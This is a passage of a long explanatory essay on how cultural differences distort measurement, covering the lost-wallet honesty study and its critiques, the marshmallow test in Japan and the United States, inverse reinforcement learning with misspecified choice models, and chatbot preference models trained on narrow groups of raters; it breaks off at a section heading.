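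The researchers had a stake in the result. In a state newspaper article, *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), one of them says they first wrote to journals "after sensing that Chinese people had been offended". This is a good reason to check their analysis, but their critics used the same data and did not dispute how many wallets were returned.

Even if email was a poor measure in China, it doesn't follow that the employees were honest or that collectivism explains what they did.

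### What a missing email reveals

Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied in a letter to the journal and argued in its supplement, *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, that emailing was still the better sign of honesty. When employees emailed, 88% of the wallets came back complete, compared with 64% when they didn't. Among recovered wallets that had held money, the money was missing from 5% if the employee had emailed and from 13% if not, although that difference could be due to chance.

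These figures show that an email is informative but that its absence reveals little. For every 100 wallets, about 27 employees emailed, and 24 of their wallets came back complete. The other 73 didn't email, but about 46 of their wallets also came back complete, so an observer who took silence for theft would have been wrong more often than not.

A likelihood ratio, as in the pen studies, makes the difference clearer. Employees whose wallets came back complete had emailed 34% of the time, and the others 11%. An email therefore favours a complete wallet by about three to one. Silence favours an incomplete or missing one by only 89 to 66, or about 1.3 to one, which is weak evidence. Email was therefore a poor measure of honesty in China, at least for judging the many people who never wrote.

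### Were the employees honest?

A wallet can also come back because a receptionist put it in a drawer and forgot about it. Whether the money is still inside is a better test, because the receptionist might be tempted to take it. About nine in ten of the recovered wallets that had held money still had it, so most of the people who could have taken it did not. When money or a whole wallet disappeared, it is hard to know whom to blame. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.* that several employees had shared responsibility for the wallet in 81% of cases. Someone may also have handed a missing wallet to the police.

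Complete recovery was lower for wallets with money, the opposite of the pattern with emails. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn objected that the comparison is unfair because money can't go missing from a wallet that never held any. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which employees were equally honest whether or not the wallet held money. Complete recovery was lower for wallets with money in 96% of the simulations, and the difference was significant in 41%, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

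Zhang and colleagues answered that a quarter of the simulated cases were impossible, such as a missing wallet with some of its contents intact. But this doesn't affect the result, because the simulation counts a missing wallet as a failure regardless of its contents.

The high recovery rate can't show how China compares with other countries, because nobody went back for the wallets anywhere else. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) pointed out that people everywhere are probably more likely to hand over a wallet when somebody comes to ask for it. The employee doesn't have to write to a stranger, and she would have to lie to the person asking in order to keep the wallet.

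Suppose that 76% of employees in some country email, the highest rate in the original study, and that both those who email and those who don't look after wallets as well as their counterparts in China. Then 0.76 × 88% + 0.24 × 64%, or about 82%, of the wallets there would come back complete, compared with 71% in China. The two countries would differ by 49 points in emailing but only 11 points in complete recovery. The real gap in recovery could be larger, smaller or even reversed, and only a similar experiment in other countries would settle it.

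### Collectivism and rice paddies

Yang and colleagues proposed that people in collectivist cultures tend to keep a lost wallet safe, while people in individualist ones tend to contact its owner. They found that countries with higher collectivism scores had lower email rates in the original data. They also reported that more wallets came back in the more collectivist Chinese provinces. They measured a province's collectivism by the share of its farmland planted with rice, because earlier researchers had argued that growing rice makes people depend on one another more than growing wheat does.

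Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn showed that the result within China came from a mistake in the regression. Leaving out details such as the employee's age and sex, the regression predicted the chance of recovering a wallet as:

recovery = b × rice percentage + k

Here b is the effect of rice, and k is a separate number for each city. Every wallet in a city has the same rice percentage, so if b goes up by 1, subtracting each city's rice percentage from its k keeps all the predictions the same. Every value of b therefore fits the data equally well. The software can produce an estimate of b only by forcing two cities to share the same k, and the estimate depends on which two.

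Yang and colleagues found that ten more percentage points of rice land was associated with a recovery rate about 4.6 points higher. When their critics changed only the city that the software used as its baseline, the estimate ranged from 7 points higher to 20 points lower. When they removed the separate city terms, the estimate fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. They then tried 4,400 versions of the corrected regression, varying the other variables, the type of regression and the measures of collectivism and recovery, and none gave a significant result.

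Zhang and colleagues replied that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, so the problem was unlikely to arise. Gelman explains that this is wrong, because a province's rice percentage is still the same for every wallet in a city. Zhang and colleagues also said that their study was too small to rule out a real association, which is true. The 4,400 regressions all use the same ten cities, so their failures to find one are not independent. But Gelman replies that a study this weak shouldn't have claimed to "reveal" that collectivism explains the differences. He recommends a multilevel model, which estimates the city differences without leaving the effect of rice undetermined. A reader of his blog who tried one reported that the association barely held for one of the three outcomes and didn't hold for the other two.

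The two groups also disagreed about a national survey in which 85% of Chinese respondents said honesty includes keeping a wallet safe, and 62% said it includes contacting the owner. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that safekeeping mattered more. Their critics counted people who wanted both as supporters of emailing, and found more than twice as many supporters as people who wanted only safekeeping. Both counts can be correct, since most people who think a receptionist should contact the owner presumably also think she shouldn't lose his wallet. But if most Chinese people expect her to contact him, a norm of safekeeping doesn't explain why so few employees did.

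The correlation between countries remains, but it concerns only emailing, because the original researchers never measured safekeeping. Collectivist countries also differ from individualist ones in wealth and probably in email habits. Collectivism could still be part of the explanation, but the evidence for it is weak.

### A WeChat code instead of an email address

Chinese employees may not use email much. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs ...*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested an easier way to reach the owner. They handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, each with a key and no money. A sticker on each wallet had a code that opened a page in WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, where the employee could press a button to phone the owner. Employees called about 59% of the time.

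Hung and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with the 7% who emailed about a wallet without money in the original study. They used fewer cities and some different kinds of institution, and most of their stickers also carried a message encouraging people to report the wallet. They didn't give any employees an email address, so they can't say how much of the difference came from WeChat. Pressing a button is also easier than writing an email, even for someone used to email.

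Still, the 59% is informative even without a comparison. If Chinese employees were following a collectivist norm of keeping the wallet and waiting, we would expect most of them not to call, however easy it was. The email habit is therefore a more promising explanation than collectivism, although randomly giving some employees an email address and others a WeChat code would test it much better.

Hung and colleagues also found that people worried about scams. In online discussions, Chinese users described owners who claimed that a returned wallet had held a lot of money and accused the person who returned it of stealing. In an online experiment with about 1,000 people, participants were more suspicious of a wallet with no money than of one with a large sum. So in China, money may have increased reporting partly because it made the wallet look less like a trap, not only because keeping it felt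 more like theft.

The researchers tried to reassure some employees with a message that the wallet was not a scam. Only 47% of them called, compared with 63% of those whose sticker had no message. Hung and colleagues think the message reminded people of a danger they already had in mind. It may also have made people suspicious who otherwise wouldn't have been, so the result doesn't show how often suspicion stops people from reporting an ordinary wallet. The researchers also didn't test people outside China, who may be just as suspicious.

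### The trouble with a single indicator

If we assume that only honest employees email, the email rate is the share of employees who are honest multiplied by the share of honest employees who email. A rate of 24% could then come from either of two very different countries:

| | Honest employees | Honest employees who email | Email rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Country B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

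Handing in another 17,000 wallets would measure the 24% more precisely but wouldn't show which country it came from. Formal tests of whether a measure works the same way across groups wouldn't help either, because they generally need several indicators and the original study had only one.

Researchers can also go back for the wallets, though this test has a different weakness. An honest employee who fails the email test because she never uses email will still have the wallet, but so may a careless one who forgot it in her drawer. Researchers could reduce both problems by putting money in every wallet, randomly varying how employees can contact the owner, and collecting the wallets afterwards. In Country A, making contact easier should greatly increase reporting, and most of the money should still be there. In Country B, it could increase reporting only a little, and much of the money would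 probably be gone.

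## Waiting for a second treat

In the marshmallow test, a young child sits alone with one treat in front of her. She can eat it whenever she likes, but if she waits until the researcher comes back, she gets two. Psychologists time her and usually take a long wait as a sign of self-control. Mischel, Shoda and Rodriguez (1989) reported that lasting differences in self-control appear before children start school.

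A child who eats the marshmallow after four minutes may have tried to wait and given in. Or she may have decided that a second marshmallow wasn't worth another eleven minutes in an empty room, or doubted that it would ever come. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018), three- and four-year-olds ordinarily waited about twelve minutes on average, but seven to nine when the adult had already broken her commitments to them.

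The test became famous because children who waited longer seemed to do better later in life, but newer evidence for this is weaker. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018) found a link with achievement at age 15 that was half as strong as the original, and it shrank by another two thirds after adjusting for other differences between the children. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* followed 113 of the original preschoolers into their late forties and found that how long they had waited as children did not predict their wealth or income. However, only 34 of them had taken the version of the test that best measures self-control.

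### A school lunch in Kyoto

In 2017 the psychologist Yuko Munakata moved with her family from Colorado to Kyoto. At their first school lunch, her children started eating, and their classmates shook their heads and waved at them to stop. Japanese schoolchildren wait until everyone has been served and say *itadakimasu* ("I humbly receive") together before eating. Munakata recalls in Scientific American's *How Culture Affects the ‘Marshmallow Test’* that this made her wonder whether Japanese children had an advantage in a test that involves waiting to eat.

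If habits of waiting explained the difference between the Japanese and American children, it should disappear with a reward that Japanese children are not used to waiting for. Munakata and her colleagues chose wrapped gifts. American children often have to wait until the end of the party to open birthday presents, and Christmas presents may sit under the tree for days. In Japan, people give presents all year round, and children usually open them immediately. At Christmas, Japanese children commonly wake to find a present by the bed and unwrap it without waiting for their parents.

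Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, report the experiment, which Munakata helped to design. They tested 80 four- and five-year-olds from around Kyoto and Osaka and 58 from around Boulder, Colorado. They randomly gave each child either a marshmallow or a small wrapped box with a toy inside, and offered her a second one if she waited. The researcher came back after 15 minutes, or earlier if the child tasted the marshmallow, tore the wrapping, opened the door or became upset. These are the median waits, meaning that half the children in each group waited at least this long:

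| | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 minutes (40 children) | 4.6 minutes (40 children) |
| United States | 3.7 minutes (26 children) | 14.5 minutes (32 children) |

Japanese children waited about three times longer for food than for gifts. The true ratio may be higher, since at least half of those given a marshmallow were still waiting when time ran out. American children waited nearly four times longer for gifts than for food. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction before the study, so they did not pick the customs to fit the results.

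### Why two rewards are better than one

If the researchers had used only marshmallows, they would probably have concluded that Japanese children are more patient than American children, and the opposite if they had used only gifts.

Suppose the gap between the two countries has two parts. P is how much longer Japanese children wait for any reward, whether because they are more patient, more obedient or more at ease in the testing room. F is how much longer they wait for food in particular, and G is how much longer they wait for gifts in particular. In minutes, the medians give:

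Marshmallow: P + F = 15.0 − 3.7 = 11.3

Gift: P + G = 4.6 − 14.5 = −9.9

The two gaps differ by about 21 minutes. If the countries differed only in general patience, F and G would both be zero and the gaps would be equal. Subtracting one line from the other removes P, so no general difference between the children, or between the ways two research teams ran the test, can explain the reversal. A researcher who compared the countries on only one reward would see the sum but couldn't separate its parts.

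The arithmetic is rough because the 15-minute limit cut off some waits, and it doesn't determine P. The medians are consistent with equal patience (P = 0), but they are just as consistent with either country's children generally waiting five minutes longer. To estimate P, researchers would need to test many more rewards, including some that neither country has customs about.

The reversal depends partly on the American children, for whom the evidence is weaker. The difference between their two groups was barely significant, and one group had only 26 children. There is much stronger evidence that the effect of the reward differed between the countries, as the researchers had predicted.

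### Habit, manners and self-control

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting is enough to prompt it. *Adaptive habits* (Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues, 2025), a review that Munakata co-wrote, argues that habits also reduce the effort an action takes. If this is right, a Japanese child may wait for a second marshmallow because she has had more practice at leaving food alone than an American child, not because she wants the marshmallow more or has more willpower.

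To test this, Yanaoka and colleagues asked parents how often their children waited at meals until others had been served. Japanese parents reported stronger habits, averaging 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 for American parents. Within Japan, children with stronger habits waited much longer for the marshmallow, with a correlation of .57. For gifts the correlation was only .20, which could be chance. This difference is some evidence that patience isn't the whole explanation for why the same children wait both at dinner and in the laboratory. If it were, waiting at dinner should also predict how long they wait for a gift.

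With 40 children in each group, however, the difference between .57 and .20 falls just short of statistical significance. Among the American children, habits of waiting to eat did not clearly predict waiting for either reward.

The researchers also measured two traits. They showed each child pictures of children breaking rules, such as leaving toys on the floor, and asked how bad this was, to see how sensitive she was to social conventions. Parents rated her inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The table compares how likely children were to give in at any given moment. A figure of 0.43, for example, means that a child was 57% less likely to give in than one who scored a unit lower:

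| Trait | Japan, marshmallow | Japan, gift | US, marshmallow | US, gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to conventions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Inhibitory control | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Sensitivity to conventions clearly predicted waiting only where waiting is customary, for marshmallows in Japan and gifts in the United States. Inhibitory control clearly predicted waiting only for gifts in Japan, where waiting for gifts is not customary. This is roughly what we would expect if children need willpower mainly when they have no habit of waiting.

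But the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested whether either trait mattered more in some combinations of country and reward than in others, and neither result was significant. Munakata writes in Scientific American that where custom supported waiting, children's ability to suppress impulses "no longer mattered". That claim is too strong, because the true figure for Japanese children with a marshmallow could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.51, so inhibitory control may have mattered as much as it did for gifts.

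### Other explanations for the reversal

The children may have liked different things. Yanaoka and colleagues asked each child how much they liked the reward they had not been tested with. Every American child who rated opening gifts gave it the top score of 5, while marshmallows averaged 4.4. So American children may have waited longer for gifts because they preferred them, and a second gift was worth more to them. But liking gifts more also makes the one on the table harder to leave alone. And Japanese children rated marshmallows and gifts about equally, so liking doesn't easily explain why they waited three times longer for marshmallows than for gifts.

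The researchers also never measured how used the children were to waiting for gifts. They inferred it from what is known about birthdays and Christmas in the two countries, so the habit explanation for the American children is based on a custom that fits the result. In UC Davis' ongoing *Delay of Gratification* study, researchers are asking the parents of about 200 children about waiting to open gifts as well as waiting to eat.

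Even with food, a habit is hard to tell from a rule. A Japanese child might wait without thinking, or she might look at the marshmallow and remember that good children don't start eating early. She would wait in both cases, and her parents would report that she waits at dinner. But waiting should be easier if it is a habit, while a child who is consciously obeying a rule may still find it hard.

In a later experiment, Yanaoka, Michaelson and Saito asked 149 Japanese children aged four to six how much effort waiting took. The children again waited longer for food than for gifts, and stronger mealtime habits again predicted longer waits for food but not for gifts. The children tended to say that waiting for food took less effort, especially if they had strong habits. Young children's reports of effort are crude, but these support the idea that the children wait for food out of habit rather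 than reluctantly obeying a rule.

In the same experiment, some children met an experimenter who behaved in an untrustworthy way. Children with stronger habits waited longer only when the experimenter was trustworthy. A fully automatic habit should have the same effect with any experimenter, so these children were probably still judging whether the second marshmallow would come.

Munakata said in a University of Colorado Boulder press release (2022) that the study does not debunk the link between waiting and later success, and suggested that habits of waiting could themselves help children succeed.

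All the children in the original experiment came from one region in each country, and their families had signed up for research databases. Children in rural Japan or in New York might behave differently. Some American families insist that nobody eats until everyone is served. If the habit explanation is right, their children should wait longer for marshmallows than American children whose families don't have that rule.

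### Other countries and other tests

*Waiting for the better reward* (Ding, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 children in Kunming with 61 in England, all aged three to five. The researchers expected the Chinese children to be better at waiting because Chinese parents and schools put more emphasis on self-restraint. A rotating tray brought a less attractive sticker reward within reach after five seconds and a better one after 15, and the child could take only one.

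The Chinese and British children did about equally well when they could see both rewards. After the researchers covered one or both rewards with opaque lids, the Chinese four- and five-year-olds chose the better reward more often than their British peers, though the three-year-olds did not. The wait was still only 15 seconds, so greater patience doesn't easily explain the gap. Ding and colleagues suggest that the Chinese children may have been better at remembering which sticker was where. All the children did the covered version second, so the gap may also reflect a difference in how quickly they got bored. We can learn little about customs from this study, because the researchers used neither food nor wrapped gifts.

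A study in South Korea and the United States is a more serious problem for the habit explanation. Koreans traditionally wait to eat until the eldest person has taken the first bite, so if the explanation is right, Korean children should be good at waiting for food. Ernst, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual and Bicultural*, offered 189 children two treats immediately or ten if they waited up to 15 minutes. Nearly all the treats were snacks. The median wait was 11.3 minutes for children in Korea, 13.3 for Korean-English bilingual children in the United States, and the full 15 for English-speaking children in the United States.

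Ernst and colleagues suggest that the test did not remind the children of the Korean custom, because it offered a choice and no elder was eating. But Yanaoka and colleagues also offered a choice and left the child alone, and the Japanese children waited anyway. Perhaps the Japanese custom carries over to the test more easily, since Japanese children also wait for snacks at school and at home. The two American groups in the Korean study also came from much richer families, which may have affected how long they waited. Without testing a second kind of reward, the researchers couldn't tell whether the groups differed in how they treat food or differed more generally.

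The Boulder children typically gave up waiting for a second marshmallow in less than four minutes, while the English-speaking American children in the Korean study typically waited the full 15. The second group was about a year older on average and stood to gain eight extra treats instead of one. A country's score for patience can evidently vary a lot with the details of the test, even when the reward is always food.

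Some children wait out of respect for adults. Niebaum and colleagues describe research in which Cameroonian children waited longer than German ones, and children waited longer if their parents valued respect for elders. They also describe Yucatec Maya children in Mexico who left the room during such tests because they didn't want to sit doing nothing. In the experiment in Japan and Colorado, opening the door ended the wait, so a child who left to avoid sitting idle would have received the same score as one who couldn't resist the marshmallow.

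## Inferring wants with the wrong model of the chooser

When researchers time how long a child waits alone with a marshmallow, they infer what she wants from what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an algorithm to make the same kind of inference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

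A typical algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards. It predicts how someone with those rewards would act, compares the prediction with what people did, adjusts the guess and repeats. The prediction requires a choice model, because a careful planner and an impulsive person can want the same thing and act differently. Skalse and Abate describe three common models, none of which includes courtesy. One assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and the other two add some randomness.

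An engineer who only wants a robot to copy people can use a false reward function that reproduces their behaviour, but a robot meant to help someone in a new situation needs an accurate model of what that person wants.

### A guest who declines the first cup

Suppose the guests in two groups want tea equally, with a strength of 2 compared with having none. In the first group, guests accept a first offer freely. Under the logistic choice rule, each accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. In the second group, guests are expected to make a ritual refusal out of courtesy, and breaking this norm by accepting a first offer subtracts 4 from the strength. The net strength is 2 − 4 = −2, so these guests accept with probability 0.12.

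A learner that ignores the penalty for breaking the norm correctly infers a strength of 2 for the first group. For the second group it infers −2, a dislike of tea, although those guests also like tea with a strength of 2.

The learner might also pool the two groups. If 80% of the guests come from the first group, the overall acceptance rate and the strength it implies are:

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

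ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

This is wrong for both groups, and fitting each group separately looks like the obvious remedy. The table compares the estimates, and shows how often each learner would be right if it always predicted the likelier answer to a first offer:

| Learner | Inferred want, first group (true value 2) | Inferred want, second group (true value 2) | First answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
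| Pools everyone | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Fits each group, ignores the norm | 2 | −2 | 88% |
| Fits each group, includes the norm | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Fitting the groups separately improves the predictions but increases the error in the second group's estimate from 1 to 4. A robot that relied on the new estimate would predict that group's first answers very well but never bring them tea. The learner that includes the norm predicts no better than the one that ignores it, because answers to first offers reveal only the want minus the norm's penalty for accepting.

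As with the last apple, the learner needs a different situation to separate the want from the penalty, such as a second offer or a pot of tea left in the guest's room, where accepting carries no penalty. If 88% of the second group accept in that situation, their want is 2, and the penalty for accepting a first offer must be 4.

Somebody still has to know which offers a guest can accept or refuse without being rude. As in the Persian and Chinese examples, courtesy may require a guest to refuse a second time, or to accept once the host has insisted enough. Even in private, a guest may decline out of habit.

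### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns her rewards into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. They then ask whether an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation could work out both parts.

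An observer who doesn't know how a person makes choices can't infer what she wants from her behaviour alone. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and does whatever she does. The pair fits her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, even when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what a person wants and how she chooses. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and follows fixed rules. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. A guest who likes tea and picks what she likes best gives the same answers as a guest who hates tea and always picks what she likes least.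 Their answers match on the first offer, on the second and in private.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the short proof because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages would not favour it.

So even the second cup of tea is evidence of what the guest wants only if we assume that she tends to take what she wants when courtesy doesn't constrain her. That is very plausible, but her choices can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. People from different cultures may share fewer. The foreign passenger in the Iranian taxi presumably knew that drivers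 like to be paid, but not that this driver would refuse the fare whether or not he wanted it.

Watching people in more situations does help if the learner already has the right choice model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which combining several environments narrowed down the possible reward functions.

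### Which errors do damage

No choice model fits people perfectly, so it is useful to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for a learner that assumes a version of the logistic rule. If the learner only needs to identify a person's best action, it can be wrong about almost everything else, as long as the person takes that action more often than any other. A norm cost of 1 meets this condition. The guest would accept 73% of first offers, and the learner would infer a want of 1, which is too low but still means that she would rather have tea. Any norm cost above 2 violates the condition, because the guest would then decline more often than she accepts.

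When the learner has to rank all possible courses of action, not just find the best one, the only harmless error is a wrong assumption about how random people's choices are. If the learner assumes people always choose perfectly, no error is guaranteed to be harmless.

The learner may also be wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future or what she expects her actions to lead to, and both errors are harmful under all three common models. Suppose a child eats her marshmallow early. If she was certain of getting a second one by waiting, then waiting must have bothered her more than a marshmallow was worth to her. If she thought she had a one-in-ten chance, it need only have bothered her more than a tenth of that.

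In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that any error about the discount rate or the person's expectations, however small, can in some cases lead the learner to infer rewards almost unrelated to the true ones. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and combining it with other data. These results describe worst cases, however, and some might disappear if the learner could rule out strange reward functions in advance.

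*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more hopeful. They also show that a tiny error in the choice model can cause a huge error in the rewards, but they had to invent a person who behaved oddly in exactly the actions the learner saw. They prove that under less contrived conditions, the average error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the choice model. The main condition is roughly that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla.

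They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. This was difficult because players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed its behaviour into the learner's choice model. The more of this behaviour they mixed in, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

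Even rough knowledge of a custom can help an observer. In the tea example, the error in the inferred want equals the part of the norm cost that the learner leaves out. A learner that assumed a cost of 3 instead of 4 would infer a want of 1 for the second group, which is too low but has the right sign.

But Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which excludes the case where the want and the norm cost are both unknown. In their study of sensitivity, Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, because two functions can be close and still rank actions in opposite orders. For example, wants of 0.1 and −0.1 are nearly equal, but a guest with the first would rather have tea and a guest with the second would rather not.

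### Options the chooser never had

A learner can also be wrong about what a person was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

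The researchers simulated people choosing a path across a grid containing lava, and gave a robot a false list of the paths each person could have taken. They then measured how much worse the robot did, by the person's own standards, than a robot with the right list. The median loss was zero for every type of false list, so the mistake often made no difference. If the person would have picked the same path from either list, assuming too many options helped slightly on average, and assuming too few hurt by the same amount.

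The average loss was much higher, at 2.06, in trials where the person couldn't take the best path and had other options that were missing from the robot's list. The two most similar types of trial had average losses of 0.23 and about zero. A few very large losses account for much of the 2.06, since there were only 24 trials of each type and the largest loss was 24.7.

Suppose a guest likes water best, then juice, then tea, then coffee. Her host has only tea and coffee, so she takes tea. A robot that believes her choices were water, juice and tea will infer that tea is her favourite of the three, when it is her least favourite. If the robot had also known about the coffee, it would at least have learned that she prefers tea to coffee.

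Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a longer list of options when in doubt. This makes the worst type of error less likely, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the list was already too long. A list can also be too long because it includes options that courtesy rules out. If a norm completely forbids accepting a first offer, accepting doesn't belong on the list, just as taking the last apple was never an option for Sen's guest.

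### Learning how people choose

An engineer could try to avoid all this by having the algorithm learn the choice model too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why picking a bias by hand is risky. In their example, a student underestimates the work a paper needs, allowing two weeks when it takes more than a month, so she works late nights and misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes her behaviour to a taste for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing all night.

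The researchers knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the algorithm would need assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that her choices are close to the best ones, or that the algorithm has already been told what she wants in some of the tasks.

They tested the approach on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. A neural network learned how rewards led to moves. The researchers then checked how much of the available reward someone could earn by pursuing the inferred wants, and how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves after the walls had changed:

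| Method | Reward earned, average | Moves predicted, range across the 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% | 54–62% |
| Assume random mistakes | 80% | 54–63% |
| Learn the choice model, with some wants known | 90% | 55–63% |
| Learn it, starting from near-perfect choices | 86% | 56–64% |
| Learn it without that starting point | 3% | 62–73% |

Learning the choice model worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the last method predicted moves best for all 12 kinds of people and was almost useless for finding out what they wanted. As with the second group of tea drinkers, better predictions came with worse estimates of people's wants. The last method's mistakes about the rewards could cancel out its mistakes about how people choose.

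The neural network also planned only approximately. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact model of her choices earned 98% of the reward, compared with 87% to 89% for the two successful learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that engineers need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know about people.

In the tea example, a host could supply the known wants by asking some guests, in confidence, whether they would like a cup. But the learner would then have to assume that other guests decide the same way these guests do, and that assumption fails when guests come from groups with different manners.

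### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to teach an AI system how altruistic two cultural groups were. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had a minute to cook as many onion soups as possible. The player in the next kitchen had to walk much further for onions, and whenever that player passed by empty-handed, a call for help appeared. The participant could help by putting an onion on a shared counter, but this left less time for her own soups. Participants didn't know that the other player was a computer program.

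In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The algorithm used this round to estimate how much each group valued the other player having an onion. On a scale where having an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, the estimates were 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The researchers then applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts and to a simulated task about giving money to a poorer neighbour. The system trained on Latino players still favoured sharing more in the kitchens, and it gave money more often in the simulated task.

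The algorithm clearly picked up the difference in behaviour, but the money task is weak evidence that it learned a general value. The researchers matched onions in the game to money in the new task by hand, and gave one system a higher reward when the neighbour had money, so it isn't surprising that this system donated more. Nobody checked whether Latino people would also donate more than White people in that task, a test that Oliveira and colleagues themselves recommend.

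The algorithm also could not tell values from norms. Its 18 inputs described where the player was, which way she faced and where the onions were. A player who cared about her neighbour and one who only thought it rude to ignore a call for help would have put the same onions on the counter. The 0.27 may therefore combine concern for the other player with the norm cost of ignoring a request, much as the −2 for tea combined a want with a cost. If so, the system could be too generous in the money task, where the neighbour never asks for anything.

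The rest of the experiment shows how much sharing depends on the situation. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, and a randomly chosen half of them received onions from the program. In the third round, back in the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. The helped participants probably felt they should return the favour or had learned that sharing was expected, since a minute of help is unlikely to have changed their lasting values. The algorithm would probably have inferred different "values" for the same people if it had learned from the third round. The two cultural groups also no longer differed significantly by then.

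The Latino group also had a higher proportion of men (about 48%, compared with 22% of the White group), and men shared more. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) report that the gap in sharing remained after they adjusted for gender, age and politics. But all these traits together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so a system that treated each person as typical of their group would often be wrong about them.

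The researchers acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions. They paid participants the same however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered participants' scores but not their pay. The researchers suggest this may have widened the gap. They also mention research in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

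A follow-up could turn off the call for help for a random half of the players. If the gap between the groups disappeared among those players, the groups probably differed in how they respond to a request. If the gap stayed the same, a difference in concern for the other player would become more likely, although some players might still feel obliged to share because they could see how far their neighbour had to walk.

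## Comparing chatbot answers: what preference models learn from narrow groups of raters

Companies that train chatbots also use raters' choices to infer what people want. A rater reads a question and two or more replies, then picks the reply she likes best.

Suppose a rater picked reply A over reply B. When engineers train a preference model on this choice, the model receives a penalty:

penalty = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))))

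The part inside the logarithm is the logistic choice rule, which gives the probability of the choice the rater made. If the two replies have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if A is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if A is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty.

Engineers then train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. Or they leave the chatbot as it is, have it write perhaps 16 replies to each question, and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

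Disagreement among the raters can disappear at this step. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to look over a letter to her landlord. One reply bluntly lists the letter's mistakes, and another praises the letter before suggesting changes. Nine in ten raters come from a group in which 80% pick the blunt reply, and the rest from a group in which 20% do. Overall, 74% pick the blunt reply, so the model gives it the higher score. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring reply would be blunt with everyone, although four in five people in the second group preferred the gentle reply. Engineers usually limit how far this training can change a chatbot, which makes the effect less extreme.

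### Who the raters were

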